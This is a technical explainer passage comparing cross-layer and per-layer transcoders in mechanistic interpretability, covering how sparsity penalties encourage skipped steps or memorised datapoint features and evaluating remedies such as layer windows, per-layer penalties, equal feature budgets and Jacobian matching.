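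Amplification has a similar effect. In many language models, the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with each layer. Each sublayer divides the stream by a measure of its length before reading it, so information that no layer renews gradually fades. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, for example, a direction written once would have about half its original share after seven layers. Ameisen and colleagues observe this growth in their 18-layer model and argue that the network must keep rewriting any information that later layers use. With PLTs, each renewal appears as another feature, as in the seven-step Copenhagen chain.

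Long chains are slow to read and fragile. If the PLT at one layer lacks the relevant feature, the path ends there in an error node, which Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If each step in a seven-step chain had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, the whole chain would survive less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A CLT needs only one feature for the same information, so only that feature has to be in its dictionary.

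A long PLT graph can still be accurate, since each layer in an amplification chain actually depends on the one before. PLTs have more difficulty when each layer computes only a rough version of a feature and the errors cancel when the layers' outputs add up. Each transcoder must then reproduce its own layer's rough version, which may be uninterpretable, because it cannot represent the clean total.

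Lange and colleagues argue that the same freedom that lets a CLT represent a persistent feature only once also lets it learn shortcuts. They propose several changes to the CLT that might keep some of the benefit of representing a feature once, but consider PLTs mainly as a comparison.

### How much worse are PLTs?

In Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons on their 18-layer model, CLTs scored better than PLTs on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and automatically scored interpretability. Replacement models built from CLTs also matched the original's most likely next token more often than those built from PLTs with the same total number of features. The test used prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident, which excluded easy tokens that any replacement would get right. Switching from PLTs to CLTs raised average attribution-graph scores more than any other change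 of method.

The graph scores are weak evidence for CLTs, because skipping real steps also shortens paths and raises replacement scores. Next-token agreement is closer to a neutral test, but shortcuts can raise it too, because a result that passes through fewer replaced layers picks up fewer errors.

Ten million CLT features also take about five times as many parameters as ten million PLT features. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so the average CLT feature has nine decoder vectors and one encoder vector, while a PLT feature has one of each. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two using equal training compute. CLTs were still better on some measures and comparable on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach the same performance. They advise that groups who find PLTs easier or less compute-intensive to train should still expect interesting results.

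Lindsey and colleagues, whose review pools work from five organisations, reached a similar conclusion on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. CLTs generally beat PLTs on replacement score at a given sparsity, even with equal parameter counts, but PLTs were "not dramatically worse". PLTs are also more practical for small research groups, which can train them a few layers at a time, while a CLT needs every layer in memory at once.

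Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether adding a skip connection to a PLT could give it the advantages of a CLT. A skip connection is a linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output, with no sparsity penalty. In principle, it lets an early feature's output pass through later layers without a new feature at each one. Skip connections lowered reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but they did not significantly improve replacement scores on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the connections also carry forward errors from earlier layers. On Llama, skip connections helped somewhat, though less than a CLT did.

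Results outside language are more mixed. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, compared the two designs in CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image model that classifies a picture by matching it to text descriptions. They kept the 128 most active features at each layer and fed each replacement's output into the layers above, so that errors could accumulate. The table gives classification accuracy after they replaced all twelve MLPs, either for only the summary token, which the model uses to classify the image, or for every token, including those representing patches of the image.

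| Dataset | Original model | Summary token, PLT | Summary token, CLT | All tokens, PLT | All tokens, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.40% | 61.74% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.46% | 80.86% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The CLT is slightly ahead on the summary token, where neither replacement does much harm. In the harder condition, the PLT leads by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points on all three datasets. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last five MLPs for all tokens, the CLT was slightly ahead again. They conclude that the two behave very similarly and continue with CLTs because the separate decoders show how much each earlier layer contributes.

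One reason for the similarity may be that the CLT made little use of its ability to write to later layers. In a related model, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that most of the reconstruction for patch tokens came from features at the same layer, with only a little from neighbouring layers. For the summary token, contributions came from many layers. The fixed number of active features may also matter. If every layer always has 128, moving work to an earlier layer doesn't reduce the total, whereas under a sparsity penalty it can reduce the loss. The experiment therefore shows that a PLT can match a CLT's accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the setting where training most rewards skipping steps.

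*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, by contrast, reports that CLTs substantially outperformed per-layer transcoders (PLTs) at generating proteins and at estimating fitness (how well a protein variant performs its function). Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, argue for CLTs in general on the grounds that methods which treat each layer independently fail to capture computation across layers. This is only partly true of PLTs. Their layers have separate training losses, but their features still read what earlier features wrote, and in the Boolean network it was the PLT that captured the computation across layers. The protein results do suggest that the disadvantage of PLTs varies a good deal between networks and may be large in some.

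### Within a layer, the PLT is free to differ

A PLT has to produce each layer's output at that layer, but not necessarily in the way the original does. For example, the datapoint features that Olah produced arose within a single layer.

The same fault could occur in the Boolean network. The sparsest PLT for it would use the twelve lookup features in the first layer, now writing only e, f, g and h, and one feature in the second. Its L0 would be 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, compared with 1.25 for a copy of the network's own neurons. The architecture allows this PLT, and a penalty that counted active features would be lower for it than for the copy.

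A PLT could even leave out the dependence between the layers. The second MLP reads the whole residual stream, which still contains a, b, c and d. Four second-layer features could each detect one of the "true" inputs directly from these and write i. They would be as sparse as a single feature that reads e, f, g and h, since only one would be active at a time, and only when the answer is "true". The graph would show the intermediate results, but with no arrow from them to the answer. The PLT that Lange and colleagues trained did not do this, possibly because one general feature is easier to learn than four specialised ones.

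In a language model, the corresponding mistake would be a late feature that reads "Dallas" and "capital" and writes "Austin", without using the "Texas" that an earlier layer had supplied. If "Dallas" nearly always comes with "Texas" in the training text, both versions of the feature predict the MLP's output about equally well. The faithful version needs fewer features overall, because one that reads "Texas" also works for Houston and San Antonio. That advantage matters most when features are scarce. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in their CLTs became more specific as the dictionaries grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. If PLTs behave the same way, enlarging them to make up for their weaker reconstruction could make this error more common.

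Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives examples of such narrow features. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer and found some features that also favour larger numbers. But one influential feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11. Goodfire says features like these look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

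Some of this narrowness may reflect the method, since Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt about the year 1711 and did not train PLTs for comparison. However, the narrow features' numbering places them at layers 7 and 9 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 11, so they are not early shortcuts. They are narrow because of when they activate, which depends on the encoder, and a PLT feature has the same kind of encoder.

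## Can long-range writing be priced or limited instead of forbidden?

A PLT prevents skipped layers by forbidding all long-range writing, including the useful kind, where one feature stands for something that many layers keep rewriting. Lange and colleagues suggest milder changes that would keep the CLT. Training could penalize a feature for every layer it writes to, or the architecture could let it write only to the next few layers. Another penalty could discourage large differences between layers in the number of active features. They had tested none of these when they proposed them, and the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper does not mention a tested remedy either. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from a reader's informal experiment, older work on a related architecture, and measurements that other researchers made for their own purposes.

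### Why another layer costs so little

In the CLT loss of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for an active feature is tanh(c‖W‖a), where a is its activation, c is a constant and W is the concatenation of its decoder vectors. Concatenating N vectors of norm 1 gives a vector of norm √N, so a feature that writes equally to sixteen layers has a decoder norm only four times that of a feature that writes to a single layer at the same strength.

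The tanh increases this advantage because it levels off at one. Suppose c times the activation is 1 and a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined decoder has length 2, so its penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four features that each write to one layer with the same strength have a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76, each. Their total is 3.05, more than three times the penalty on the single feature for the same amount of writing.

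An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the same penalty formula for dictionaries in which each feature has one decoder vector. In that case, the decoder norm only prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activations and scaling up its decoder vector to compensate. The reduced penalty appears when a feature has many decoder vectors and the formula treats them as a single vector.

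Lange and colleagues propose replacing the length of the joined vector with the sum of the lengths of its parts. They consider this the most promising near-term experiment because it leaves the architecture unchanged and raises the penalty for writing to N layers from about √N to about N. If the penalty were proportional to the norm, this would match the penalty for N separate features. But if the sum simply goes inside the tanh, the penalty for the four-layer feature is tanh(4), or 0.999, which is hardly more than before.

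Summing the norms can even reduce the penalty for adding another layer. Extending the same feature to a fifth layer adds 0.013 under the standard penalty but only 0.0006 under the summed one, because the summed norm has already pushed the feature onto the flat part of the curve. For a weakly active feature, where c times the activation is 0.1, the penalty for writing to four layers is 0.20 with the joined norm and 0.38 with summed norms, compared with 0.40 for four separate features. Summing the norms therefore has roughly the intended effect on weak features but almost none on strong ones.

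Applying a separate tanh to each layer's decoder vector would avoid this problem:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

This roughly counts the pairs of an active feature and a layer it writes to. It would probably also shorten the reach of many features, because the tanh curve is steep for faint writes and flat for strong ones. Another option is to sum the norms without the tanh, but a penalty proportional to activation also shrinks useful features. The table compares the options for the example above, with c times the activation equal to 1.

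| Sparsity penalty | One feature writing to four layers | Four features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh of the joined norm (standard) | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| Tanh of the summed norms | 0.999 | 3.05 |
| Separate tanh for each layer | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Summed norms without a tanh | 4 | 4 |
| Number of active features | 1 | 4 |

### What a fair price would change

A fair penalty on long-range writing removes the shortcut's advantage without giving the true mechanism one. In the Dallas example, a shortcut feature that writes "Texas" to one layer and "Austin" to another would add two units to the sparsity penalty. The faithful pair of features would add the same amount, so the penalty would no longer favour either.

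In the Boolean network, the true mechanism would still have the larger penalty. Suppose each active feature is penalized one unit for every layer it writes to. The lookup table with twelve features writes to both layers on the four "true" inputs and to only the first layer on eight others, so its average penalty is (4 × 2 + 8 × 1)/16, or 1. Copying the network's own five neurons gives a penalty of 1.25. The gap is narrower than under a plain count of active features, where the lookup table's penalty was 0.75.

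The size of the dictionary might then determine whether the replacement model learns reusable steps, because these need fewer features in total, which is an advantage when features are scarce.

Experiments with crosscoders suggest that a fair penalty on long-range writing would not turn a CLT back into a set of PLTs. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose features can read from and write to several layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) trained one on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty multiplied each activation by the sum of the feature's per-layer decoder norms, with no tanh, so it grew in proportion to that sum. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs, since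 it did not have to learn the same concept again at every layer. Most of its features peaked at one layer, but many kept a substantial decoder norm across most or all of the network.

Those features reconstruct the residual stream, which carries old information forward by itself, so features that span many layers are more natural there than in a CLT, which predicts what each MLP adds. Still, the result makes it likely that some sharing across layers would remain under a fair penalty on long-range writing. Some shortcuts would probably remain too. Lindsey and colleagues warned in the same note that tracing an effect straight back to a feature's first layer probably describes a different causal mechanism from the one in the underlying model.

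They also report that the joined norm gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features across the model. They chose summed norms anyway, partly because they wanted to find features specific to particular layers. They don't report how much worse the trade-off was with summed norms, and a CLT with a tanh might behave differently.

A per-layer penalty also cannot separate a shortcut from a feature that really persists. Lange and colleagues point out that a CLT can represent the two identically, with a single early feature writing to a much later layer, and the penalty would then be the same for both. The team therefore suspects that a CLT of the current design may have to give up some faithfulness to represent persistent features compactly.

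### One informal attempt

Hansen, who commented on their work, had tried summed norms while training CLTs for Qwen 3. The summed norms made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread across layers, but they widened the range of decoder norms, and with it the range of effective activation strengths. This made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* describes the released CLTs, which cover models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

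Saturation would explain both observations, but this is an inference that Hansen did not test. If many features were already on the flat part of the curve, a larger norm would barely change their penalty, and training would do little to narrow their reach. With a wider range of norms, no single constant would suit every feature, because some would saturate while others remained on the steep part.

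Hansen described this as experimenting "a little" and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence against the remedy. It also concerns only the spread of active features, and a CLT could skip fewer steps even if that spread stayed uneven. A follow-up could train the Boolean CLT with a separate tanh for each layer and check whether the second layer's features become active. This would take little compute, and the right answer is known.

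Hansen also suggested a loss term that penalises decoder norms directly. Such a term would need a safeguard, because training could halve every decoder vector and double every activation, which would lower the term without changing any output or the tanh penalty. Penalising the share of a feature's decoder that goes to later layers would avoid this, since rescaling leaves the share unchanged, but it would penalise persistent features just as heavily.

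### When there is no price to change

Several current training methods have no decoder norm in their sparsity penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an open collection of sparse models for Google's Gemma 3, use a penalty that pulls the number of active features towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\|a\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2,$$

where $\|a\|_0$ is the number of active features. A feature counts once whether it writes to one layer or to all of them, so under this penalty additional layers are free.

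Instead of using a sparsity penalty, TopK training keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. In Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues pool the features of all 36 layers and keep the 360 highest-scoring ones for each token. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Of two features with an activation of 1, one that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer scores 1, and one that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers scores 2. Writing to more layers therefore improves a feature's chance of being selected.

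This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the features that contribute most to the reconstruction. But the remedy for the tanh penalty would backfire here, because summing the norms would raise the wide feature's score to 4. A closer equivalent would be to have a feature that writes to four layers take up four of the 360 places. Zhuo and colleagues did not try this, and it would complicate the sparse decoding that makes their method fast, because that decoding relies on a fixed number of active features.

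### Writing only to nearby layers

A window limits how far a feature can write, regardless of the sparsity method. With a five-layer window, a feature at layer 10 can contribute only to the MLP outputs of layers 10 to 14. A one-layer window gives a PLT, and a window that covers the whole network gives an ordinary CLT.

Windows also save a lot of memory. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs 80 + 79 + … + 1, or 3,240, decoder matrices. With a five-layer window, the first 76 layers need five matrices each and the last four need 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 390. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because software that processes only the active features already reduces computation. McDougall and colleagues report that with such software the computation in their multi-layer models grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of parameters still grows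 with the square of that number.

A window's effect on skipping depends on how far apart the steps are. Suppose a network writes "Texas" at layer 10 and each feature can write only within a five-layer window. One feature can still write both "Texas" and "Austin" if the network computes "Austin" at layer 13, but not if it computes "Austin" at layer 20. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a window leaves the incentive to skip steps in place and that features can still chain one window to the next. They nevertheless expect a large benefit with modest drawbacks, because many of the bad cases they saw involved long-range writing. They do not report how far apart the skipped steps usually were.

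Blocking a long shortcut also doesn't guarantee that the true step will return. Some feature near layer 20 must now write "Austin", but it could still do so without using "Texas", as a PLT feature could. The Boolean network can't be used to choose a window because it has only two layers, so a two-layer window is already a full CLT.

Windows would keep much of the convenience of cross-layer features. A concept that the network renews at seven successive layers would need two features with a five-layer window, seven in a PLT and one in a full CLT. If each feature had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, both windowed features would be present 81% of the time, compared with 48% for all seven PLT features. A concept renewed at all 80 layers would need 16 windowed features.

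The effect on performance may be less favourable. Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders in which each feature read from and wrote to a local window of K layers, hoping to keep most of the benefit of full reach with less compute. As K rose from one layer to the whole network, the loss changed roughly linearly, and no window size stood out as a good compromise. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. If CLTs behaved the same way, a five-layer window in an 18-layer model would capture only about a quarter of the improvement from full reach (4 of the 17 additional layers).

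That comparison used the training loss, so it shows how much a window raises the loss but not whether the window improves faithfulness. A window might raise the loss less in CLTs for vision models, since the one Chatzoudis and colleagues examined made little use of long-range writing for image patches.

### Has anyone trained a windowed CLT?

The large open releases do not use windows. McDougall and colleagues describe a decoder for every pair of layers, which takes so many resources that they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five model sizes, they also trained crosscoders on four selected layers (7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1-billion-parameter model). This also saves memory, but it is almost the opposite of a window, because a feature can write across wide gaps and the crosscoder does not model the layers in between.

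One step in training these models might even encourage skipping. To save time, McDougall and colleagues build each multi-layer model from features already trained for single layers, starting with the earliest. To avoid duplicates, they pass over later features whose encoder directions have the largest dot products with the decoder direction of a feature already chosen. For SAEs, a large dot product usually means that two features represent the same thing. For transcoders, it can also mean that the later feature reads what the earlier one writes, as an "Austin" feature would read "Texas". If they applied the rule unchanged to transcoders, it would tend to leave out features that continue a computation. Further training could restore them, and McDougall and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

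Open libraries for training CLTs offer other restrictions. *CLT-Forge* (Draye et al.) lets features write to all later layers but saves computation by decoding only the active ones. The library *decode clt* can cut the number of parameters by sharing decoders between layers. In one version, each feature uses a single decoder vector for every later layer. In the other, each destination layer has one decoder, which the features of all earlier layers share.

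The version with one vector per feature might discourage skipping more precisely than a window would. A feature could still represent "Copenhagen" being renewed at many layers, since that mostly repeats one direction. It could not write "Texas" at layer 10 and "Austin" at layer 20, because it would have to write the same mixture at both, and training would penalize the resulting error. Sharing decoders by destination would allow that shortcut, since a feature could still write different vectors to different layers. Nobody appears to have tested either form of sharing for faithfulness. The one-vector restriction could also increase error where no skipping is involved, because the crosscoder study found that most features' decoder directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even while their norms stayed large.

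The closest thing to a trained short-range CLT is in *Chessformer* (2026), which trained a CLT on only the fourth and fifth layers of a chess model called MAIA-3, partly to save compute and partly because those layers seemed the most interpretable. Features at the fourth layer could write to both layers. The reported reconstruction error is 1.6% at a "sparsity" of 0.90, which presumably means that about a tenth of the features were active. If so, this CLT was much denser than those for language models, and its low error is weak evidence about how much a window would increase error at their level of sparsity. *Chessformer* did not compare this CLT with one of longer range or test whether it skipped steps. Skipping can occur even with two adjacent layers, as in the Boolean network.

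### Evening out the active features

Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising extreme differences in L0 between layers, which they regard as a sign of skipped computation. A simple version would add the variance of the layers' L0 values to the loss. They warn that this could force the CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little.

Per-Layer TopK, the strictest version of this idea, gives every layer the same number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues compared it with Cross-Layer TopK, which lets training decide how to divide the total among layers. Both CLTs had 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B and used 360 active features per token. Their other settings were also the same, so the differences between them give a fair estimate of the effect of equal budgets.

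| Measure | Equal budget per layer | Budget divided during training |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Completeness | 0.894 | 0.902 |

FVU increases by about 2%. According to the scaling law Zhuo and colleagues fitted to their own method, making up for this would take about 17% more active features, or roughly 420 per token instead of 360. The increase occurs mainly in the middle of the network. With equal budgets, FVU exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and flexible budgets reduced it there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. In the last nine layers, FVU was lower with equal budgets, by as much as 2.2 points.

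The drop in the replacement score is harder to interpret, because skipping real steps can raise that score. All three methods that allowed uneven budgets scored at least as high as the equal one. The most uneven was a JumpReLU CLT, whose layers averaged between 1.35 and 28.49 active features. It had the second-highest replacement score despite by far the worst FVU, 32.17%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger total of 452 active features, which gives influence more paths through the graph. Skipping could also have contributed by shortening paths. Some of the drop under equal budgets might therefore come from less skipping, which would be a benefit. The study measured reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, but not whether either CLT followed the network's own steps.

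Its figures do show why unevenness is a poor target for a penalty. With flexible budgets, layer 16 had the most active features, 14.36 on average, and layer 36 had the fewest, 0.90. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct under equal budgets. Most of the variation in that range seems to reflect differences in how hard the layers are to reconstruct, and a penalty on uneven L0 would suppress that variation too.

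The pattern at the two ends of the network looks more like skipped computation. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features even though the early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to the ability of early features to write to later layers with little extra penalty. They give the same reason for the small budgets of the last layers, whose outputs come partly from earlier features. But early features would also write to later layers if they represented information that the network does carry forward, so even this pattern does not settle the question.

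Equal budgets would not stop long-range writing either, because an early feature in Per-Layer TopK can still write to every later layer. It can put both "Texas" and "Austin" in place, while the ten active features at the "Austin" layer correct small errors or represent something else. The CLT would then still be missing the same step, even though its active features were spread evenly across layers. Equal budgets do remove one reason to skip steps, since moving work to an earlier layer no longer frees up an active feature for use elsewhere. Adding a window would also limit how far features can write, but there is no evidence yet on whether the two work well together.

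### Do far-reaching features match anything in the network?

All these remedies assume that long-range decoders are where a CLT departs from the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this in two open CLTs, one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. For each feature i at layer ℓ, they calculated the cross-layer decoder ratio, which is the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

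$$\frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}.$$

A PLT feature has a ratio of 0. A feature that writes equally to its own layer and the next has a ratio of 0.5, and one that writes equally to its own layer and four later ones has a ratio of 0.8.

They then measured the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder direction and the closest neuron input direction at the layer the feature reads from. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the four layers they examined in each model. Features that did not match a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group that did match had ratios of around 0.5.

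Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original computation, although they call the investigation preliminary. They base this partly on per-layer transcoders, where the features that match neurons account for nearly all the agreement with the original layer's derivatives. They did not repeat that measurement on the CLTs.

Faithful far-reaching features could also produce this correlation. If a network spreads one concept over neurons in several layers, a CLT feature that captures the concept should write to all those layers and should not closely match any single neuron. A better test would block the signal between those layers for features with high ratios, to see whether the layers work in parallel or in sequence.

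The features that do resemble neurons may be more revealing. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, but a matching CLT feature with a ratio of 0.5 has half its squared decoder length in later layers. That half must come from what those layers do when the neuron is active. They might only amplify the neuron's output, or they might compute something new from it. In the second case, the feature has absorbed a later step even though its encoder matches a real neuron. Comparing the directions the feature writes at each layer would be a first way to distinguish the two cases.

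## Does matching the network's derivatives force the same mechanism?

Limiting where a feature can write doesn't constrain what makes it activate, so a PLT, or a CLT with a short window, can still memorise a repeated input with a datapoint feature. To address this, Olah proposes adding a loss term that compares the transcoder's derivatives with those of the original layer. The evidence is one very small experiment, which Olah asks readers to treat like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

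### A transcoder for the absolute value

The original network in the experiment takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. No neuron takes more than one number as input, so we know exactly what a faithful transcoder should look like.

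Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly the original two features per number. With a penalty on the plain sum of activations, it uses its spare capacity for duplicate features and the result is messier.

Olah then made a fixed fraction of the training inputs identical, all equal to $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The original network has no special mechanism for $p$. But with $p$ making up 5% of the data, a level that Olah chose so that memorising it would be only marginally worthwhile, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

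$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Here $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three inputs, $b$ is a threshold, and $\lambda$ is the steepness of the response (not the weight of the sparsity penalty, as in earlier formulas). To output exactly $p$ when the input is $p$, the feature needs $3\lambda - b = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, it is active only when the three numbers add up to more than 2, which is rare in sparse data.

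The faithful solution needs three active features on $p$, while the datapoint feature produces the same output alone. The ordinary features for the first three numbers must then be inactive on $p$, or they would add the answer a second time. In Olah's transcoder, their encoder directions had rotated until $p$ no longer activated them. A feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, for instance, would give 1 on (1, 0, 0) and 0 on $p$, but it would also give 0.5 on (1, 1, 0), where the right value is 1, so memorising one point also distorts the ordinary features.

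Olah found that datapoint features depend on the product of how often $p$ appears and how strong the sparsity penalty is. One would expect this from the trade-off, because the feature reduces the number of active features by two every time $p$ appears. This lowers the loss in proportion to that product, while the extra error on other inputs depends little on either quantity. Both conditions are easy to meet, since training text for language models contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, and nearly all transcoders have a sparsity penalty or a fixed budget of active features.

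Olah measures memorisation by taking the vector that a feature writes on $p$, computing its length along the direction of $p$, subtracting the largest of the vector's first three entries and setting negative results to zero. An ordinary feature writes (1, 0, 0) and scores 0, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. A datapoint feature writes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. The transcoder's memorisation score is the sum over all features. Olah calls it crude, but it has the advantage that no training loss includes it.

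### Why the Jacobian depends on the mechanism

Both solutions reproduce $p$ perfectly, but their Jacobians differ. To see why, write a ReLU layer as a sum over its neurons or features,

$$f(x) = \sum_i d_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $e_i$ holds the input weights of unit $i$ and $d_i$ its output weights. A small change $\Delta x$ changes the activation of an active unit by $e_i \cdot \Delta x$ and leaves an inactive one at zero. The output therefore changes by the sum of $d_i\,(e_i \cdot \Delta x)$ over the active units, which means that the Jacobian is

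$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of $d_i$ with an entry of $e_i$.

Olah's case for the Jacobian starts from the idea that a layer's mechanism lies in its weights. Comparing weights directly does not work, because many sets of weights can produce the same computation. For example, one can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. Neither operation changes the Jacobian, which is a sum of outer products of the active neurons' input and output weights. The Jacobian is therefore a kind of standard form for the weights, and it also records which neurons are active together.

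However, matching the Jacobian at one input is not enough to identify the original neurons. On $p$, the three faithful features give the identity matrix, but so would three features that read and write along any other three perpendicular directions of length 1. The way the Jacobian changes between inputs identifies the original neurons. When $x_1$ goes from positive to negative, only the top left entry changes, from 1 to −1, and a mixture of the three numbers could not reproduce this. So the argument only works if the Jacobians match across many inputs, including ones on both sides of each neuron's threshold.

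On the first three dimensions, the true Jacobian at $p$ is the identity, while the datapoint feature's is $\lambda$ times the all-ones matrix. (In the other dimensions $p$ is zero, where the absolute value has a corner and no derivative.) The sum of the squared differences between the two matrices is

$$3(1-\lambda)^2 + 6\lambda^2,$$

since three diagonal entries are wrong by $1-\lambda$ and six others by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is 6. Its minimum is 2, at $\lambda = 1/3$, and no other single feature could do better, because the Jacobian of one feature has rank one.

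The value of $\lambda$ that minimizes the difference, $1/3$, also makes the feature active on inputs where it should be inactive. Perfect reconstruction with this value requires $b = 0$, so the feature would be active whenever the first three inputs have a positive sum. On (1, 0, 0), it would output $1/3$ in each of the three places. Keeping it inactive on that input requires a $\lambda$ of at least $1/2$, which makes the difference at least 2.25.

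A rough calculation suggests how heavily the loss should weight this difference. Suppose the loss adds $s$ for each active feature and $\mu$ for each unit of squared difference between Jacobians. Each time $p$ appears, the datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty by $2s$ and raises the Jacobian penalty by at least $2\mu$. If $\mu$ is larger than $s$, memorising $p$ therefore increases the total loss, however often $p$ appears. This calculation ignores solutions that mix the two kinds of feature, and a tanh penalty only approximates a count of active features. But it shows why the remedy could work even when $p$ is repeated many times, since repetition scales both changes equally.

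### Estimating the difference cheaply

Jacobian matching adds the squared Frobenius norm of the difference to the loss, which is the sum of its squared entries:

$$L_J = \|J_{MLP}(x) - J_{TC}(x)\|_F^2.$$

Computing it directly would be very expensive. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski study, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Random vectors avoid this. Let $D$ be the difference between the Jacobians and let $v$ be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of $vv^{\top}$ is the identity. Then

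$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} D^{\top} D\, v\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(D^{\top} D\;\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]\big)$$
$$= \mathrm{tr}(D^{\top} D) = \|D\|_F^2.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $Dv$ is the difference between the two layers' responses to a tiny input change along $v$, and software can compute it without building either matrix. Olah's version includes a constant factor $K$, which corrects for the length of the random vectors and equals the number of input dimensions when the vectors have length 1.

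For the datapoint feature with $\lambda = 1/3$, the true difference is 2. If each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 at random, there are eight possible vectors. Two of them, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), give an estimate of 0 because the datapoint feature responds correctly when all three inputs move together. The other six each give 8/3. The average equals the true difference, although no single estimate does.

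In practice, a few vectors seem to be enough. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) used random projections to penalise the size of a small digit classifier's Jacobian, and found that one or three projections gave almost the same result as the exact calculation. If the random vectors are on the input side, as in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), each vector takes one forward pass that also propagates derivatives. Training a transcoder this way would need such a pass through both the transcoder and the original MLP, whereas ordinary training can reuse stored inputs and outputs. Olah says the calculation takes little compute but gives no timings.

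### What the penalty fixed and what it left

When the loss included the Jacobian term, the datapoint feature disappeared and the memorisation score fell sharply. Training did not optimise that score, so this is fair evidence that the Jacobian term changed the mechanism and not just the derivatives.

Jacobian matching did not fully fix the problem. Olah compares each learned feature's contributions over many inputs with those of ideal circuits, namely the original neurons and the memorising feature. After matching, the features for the first three numbers were still slightly rotated, with a remainder that none of the ideal circuits explained. The memorisation score would not show this because it detects only features that write several of the three outputs at once.

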